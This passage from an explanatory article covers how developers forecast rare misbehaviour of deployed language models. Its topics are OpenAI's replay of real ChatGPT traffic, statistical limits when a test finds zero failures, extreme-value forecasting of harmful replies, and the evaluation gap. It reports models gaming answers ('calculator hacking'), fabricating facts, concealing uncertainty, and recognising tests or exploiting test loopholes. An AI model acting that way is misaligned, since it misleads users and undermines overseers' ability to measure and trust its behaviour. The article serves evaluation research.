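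The first factor is the error from the change in conversations, and the second is the error from the simulation. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, the forecast is 40% of the actual rate. The errors can also partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed it. Their explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no test of the changed software on a later release of ChatGPT.

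A developer can measure some of this error in advance by replaying the old model on its own traffic. GPT-5.2's replayed rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0. Raising the forecast for GPT-5.4 in the same proportion would have changed it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But this correction improves the forecast for only four of the nine kinds of disallowed content in the comparison, so it is not reliable.

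The mix of conversations also matters. A misbehaviour's rate often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period but now think the most recent ones would have been better. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

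Replaying conversations that involve tools is harder because an agent may edit files or send messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

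A second copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without this extra information and 49.5% of the time with it. Random guessing would give 50%. A person or a different model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 misses. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but does not compare them with what happened after the model's release.

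### What zero failures can establish

Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay at all. Suppose a model fails on a share *r* of users' requests, and a tester draws *n* requests at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

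| Representative trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 trials are 300 problems in ten wordings each, and a model that solves one wording usually solves the others, the limit is closer to 1%. Extra wordings help find brittle reasoning but add little information about problems outside the test.

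The trials also have to represent real use, so adversarial trials do not provide such a limit. If a tester writes 3,000 trick questions and the model answers them all correctly, its failure rate on similar trick questions is probably below 0.1%. That result does not limit its failure rate on users' questions, which may contain other traps. This is true even if the trick questions are harder than anything users will ask, because a model with brittle reasoning can pass hard questions and fail easier ones.

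In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in real use it gave 11.4 per 100,000. Failures on adversarial trials are also hard to convert into a real-world rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, about 150 times its real rate of hateful replies. OpenAI tried to forecast real-world rates from such scores by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, 16 times too low.

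OpenAI estimates that its replay can detect failures that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example of the failure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

The lowest rate the audit can detect is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because it can't search for a known pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed the audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 has a 99.5% chance of appearing that often. The audit found nothing new. In a test on past data, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common, and one success gives little information about how often the audit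 misses new misbehaviour.

### Estimating failures that have not happened yet

A test with no failures can still provide useful information, because some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to extrapolate from small tests to larger ones. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe in a test that tries it once.

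Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large *n* the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) often shrinks as a power of *n*:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have about 1.7%. The tester has forecast a much riskier request than any in the test.

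Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk across many requests can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The researchers' main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

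Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of requests. They also varied the number of requests but not the kind, so the results do not show how the method handles distribution shift, which happens in practice when attackers change their requests after the first ones fail.

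A tester could apply the same mathematics to reasoning errors by running each problem many times and recording how often the answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues did not try this, but it might work for errors that come and go between runs, since a small test would pick up some of them. It would work less well if a misleading cue produces the same wrong answer every time and problems without the cue never produce it. The test might then contain no problems that only occasionally produce the error, which the method needs to extrapolate from.

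### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

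Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate are enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to determine whether a problem has doubled in frequency.

WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times larger for this group than for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 that they give for all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are in the group. Both figures could be true if they calculated the averages differently and a few errors were enormous. Either way, WildChat is a weak guide to these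 misbehaviours, partly because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense, since the reply alone may not show that the model had doubts.

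### Applying the replay to reasoning errors

Unlike most tests of brittle reasoning, the replay uses wording from real users. Their typos, irrelevant details and half-finished questions appear about as often as they do in practice, so developers don't have to guess which perturbations matter. If a developer could grade the model's replies for correctness, they could directly estimate how often brittle reasoning and missing knowledge affect users.

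Grading is the obstacle, because a model can recognise hateful text by reading it but usually has to solve a problem to recognise a wrong answer. Real questions also come without an answer key, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the new model will mark the error as correct. A partial solution would be to replay each question both as the user wrote it and in a reworded form, and count how often the answer changes. This would detect only errors that depend on the wording, and the OpenAI study did not try it.

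Even for misbehaviour, OpenAI compares what GPT-5 flags before release with what it flags afterwards. If GPT-5 misses half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can look accurate when the true rate is twice the forecast. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but some of them depend on the model's private reasoning to detect dishonesty and would stop working if future models reasoned less openly.

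The traffic also excludes business accounts, access through other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data. A hospital or law firm that wants a failure rate for its own documents would therefore need to run its own replay. All the forecasts come from one company's models. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing rather than a replacement.

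### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model behaves in tests before release and how it behaves in use. Four months before OpenAI announced its replay method, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder because models were distinguishing tests from real use more often and exploiting loopholes in the tests.

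The replay seems to help with the first problem by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of ordinary tests. Ordinary tests were often recognisable by exam-style questions or requests for a file with a typical name. A model can hardly adapt to a test that looks like ordinary use, though these results don't show whether a model behaves differently when it does recognise a test.

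Test format can also contribute to the gap. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple choice and open questions. A developer who tests a model in one format and releases a product that uses another could see a gap of that size even if the model never suspects it is being tested.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to good results in practice. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's internal tests, but an outside study found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of patients. In another case, about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote in a security study had known kinds of vulnerability,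 which tests of whether code works do not measure.

Mondal and Bhardwaj identify three patterns. Developers measure something easier than what they care about, such as fluency instead of accuracy. They measure performance while people use a system and miss the skills people lose over time. Or they report an average that hides failures for particular groups. The Copilot case fits the first pattern, and a set of AUROC scores from one hospital could easily hide the group failures described in the third.

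The cases show that the gap can be large, but not how common it is, because Mondal and Bhardwaj selected only failures. If 40 systems had passed similar tests, 28 failures would make those tests nearly worthless, but if 4,000 had passed, the tests would have been right more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's study gives a better idea of how common the gap is, because it counts both the forecasts that came true and those that didn't.

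Several of the 28 cases also don't involve generative AI, including the sepsis system and a score that courts use to predict reoffending. Others are not deployments, such as the concern, based on studies of how people learn, that AI summaries might weaken memory. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of cases, giving it as 28, 25 or 24 in different places, and its table describes the sepsis system's outside results as reasonable or high.

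Mondal and Bhardwaj want developers to measure whether people achieve their goals over weeks or months, though they accept that this is expensive. They argue that monitoring after release is essential but comes too late to prevent the first harms. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends combining testing before release with monitoring afterwards, as regulators of medical devices do. In one of its examples, health officials issued guidance on who should take part in pre-approval trials after an incident database showed that some devices failed more often for patients of particular races. OpenAI similarly used real traffic to check its simulation, and the real rate of calculator hacking showed how large the simulation's error was.
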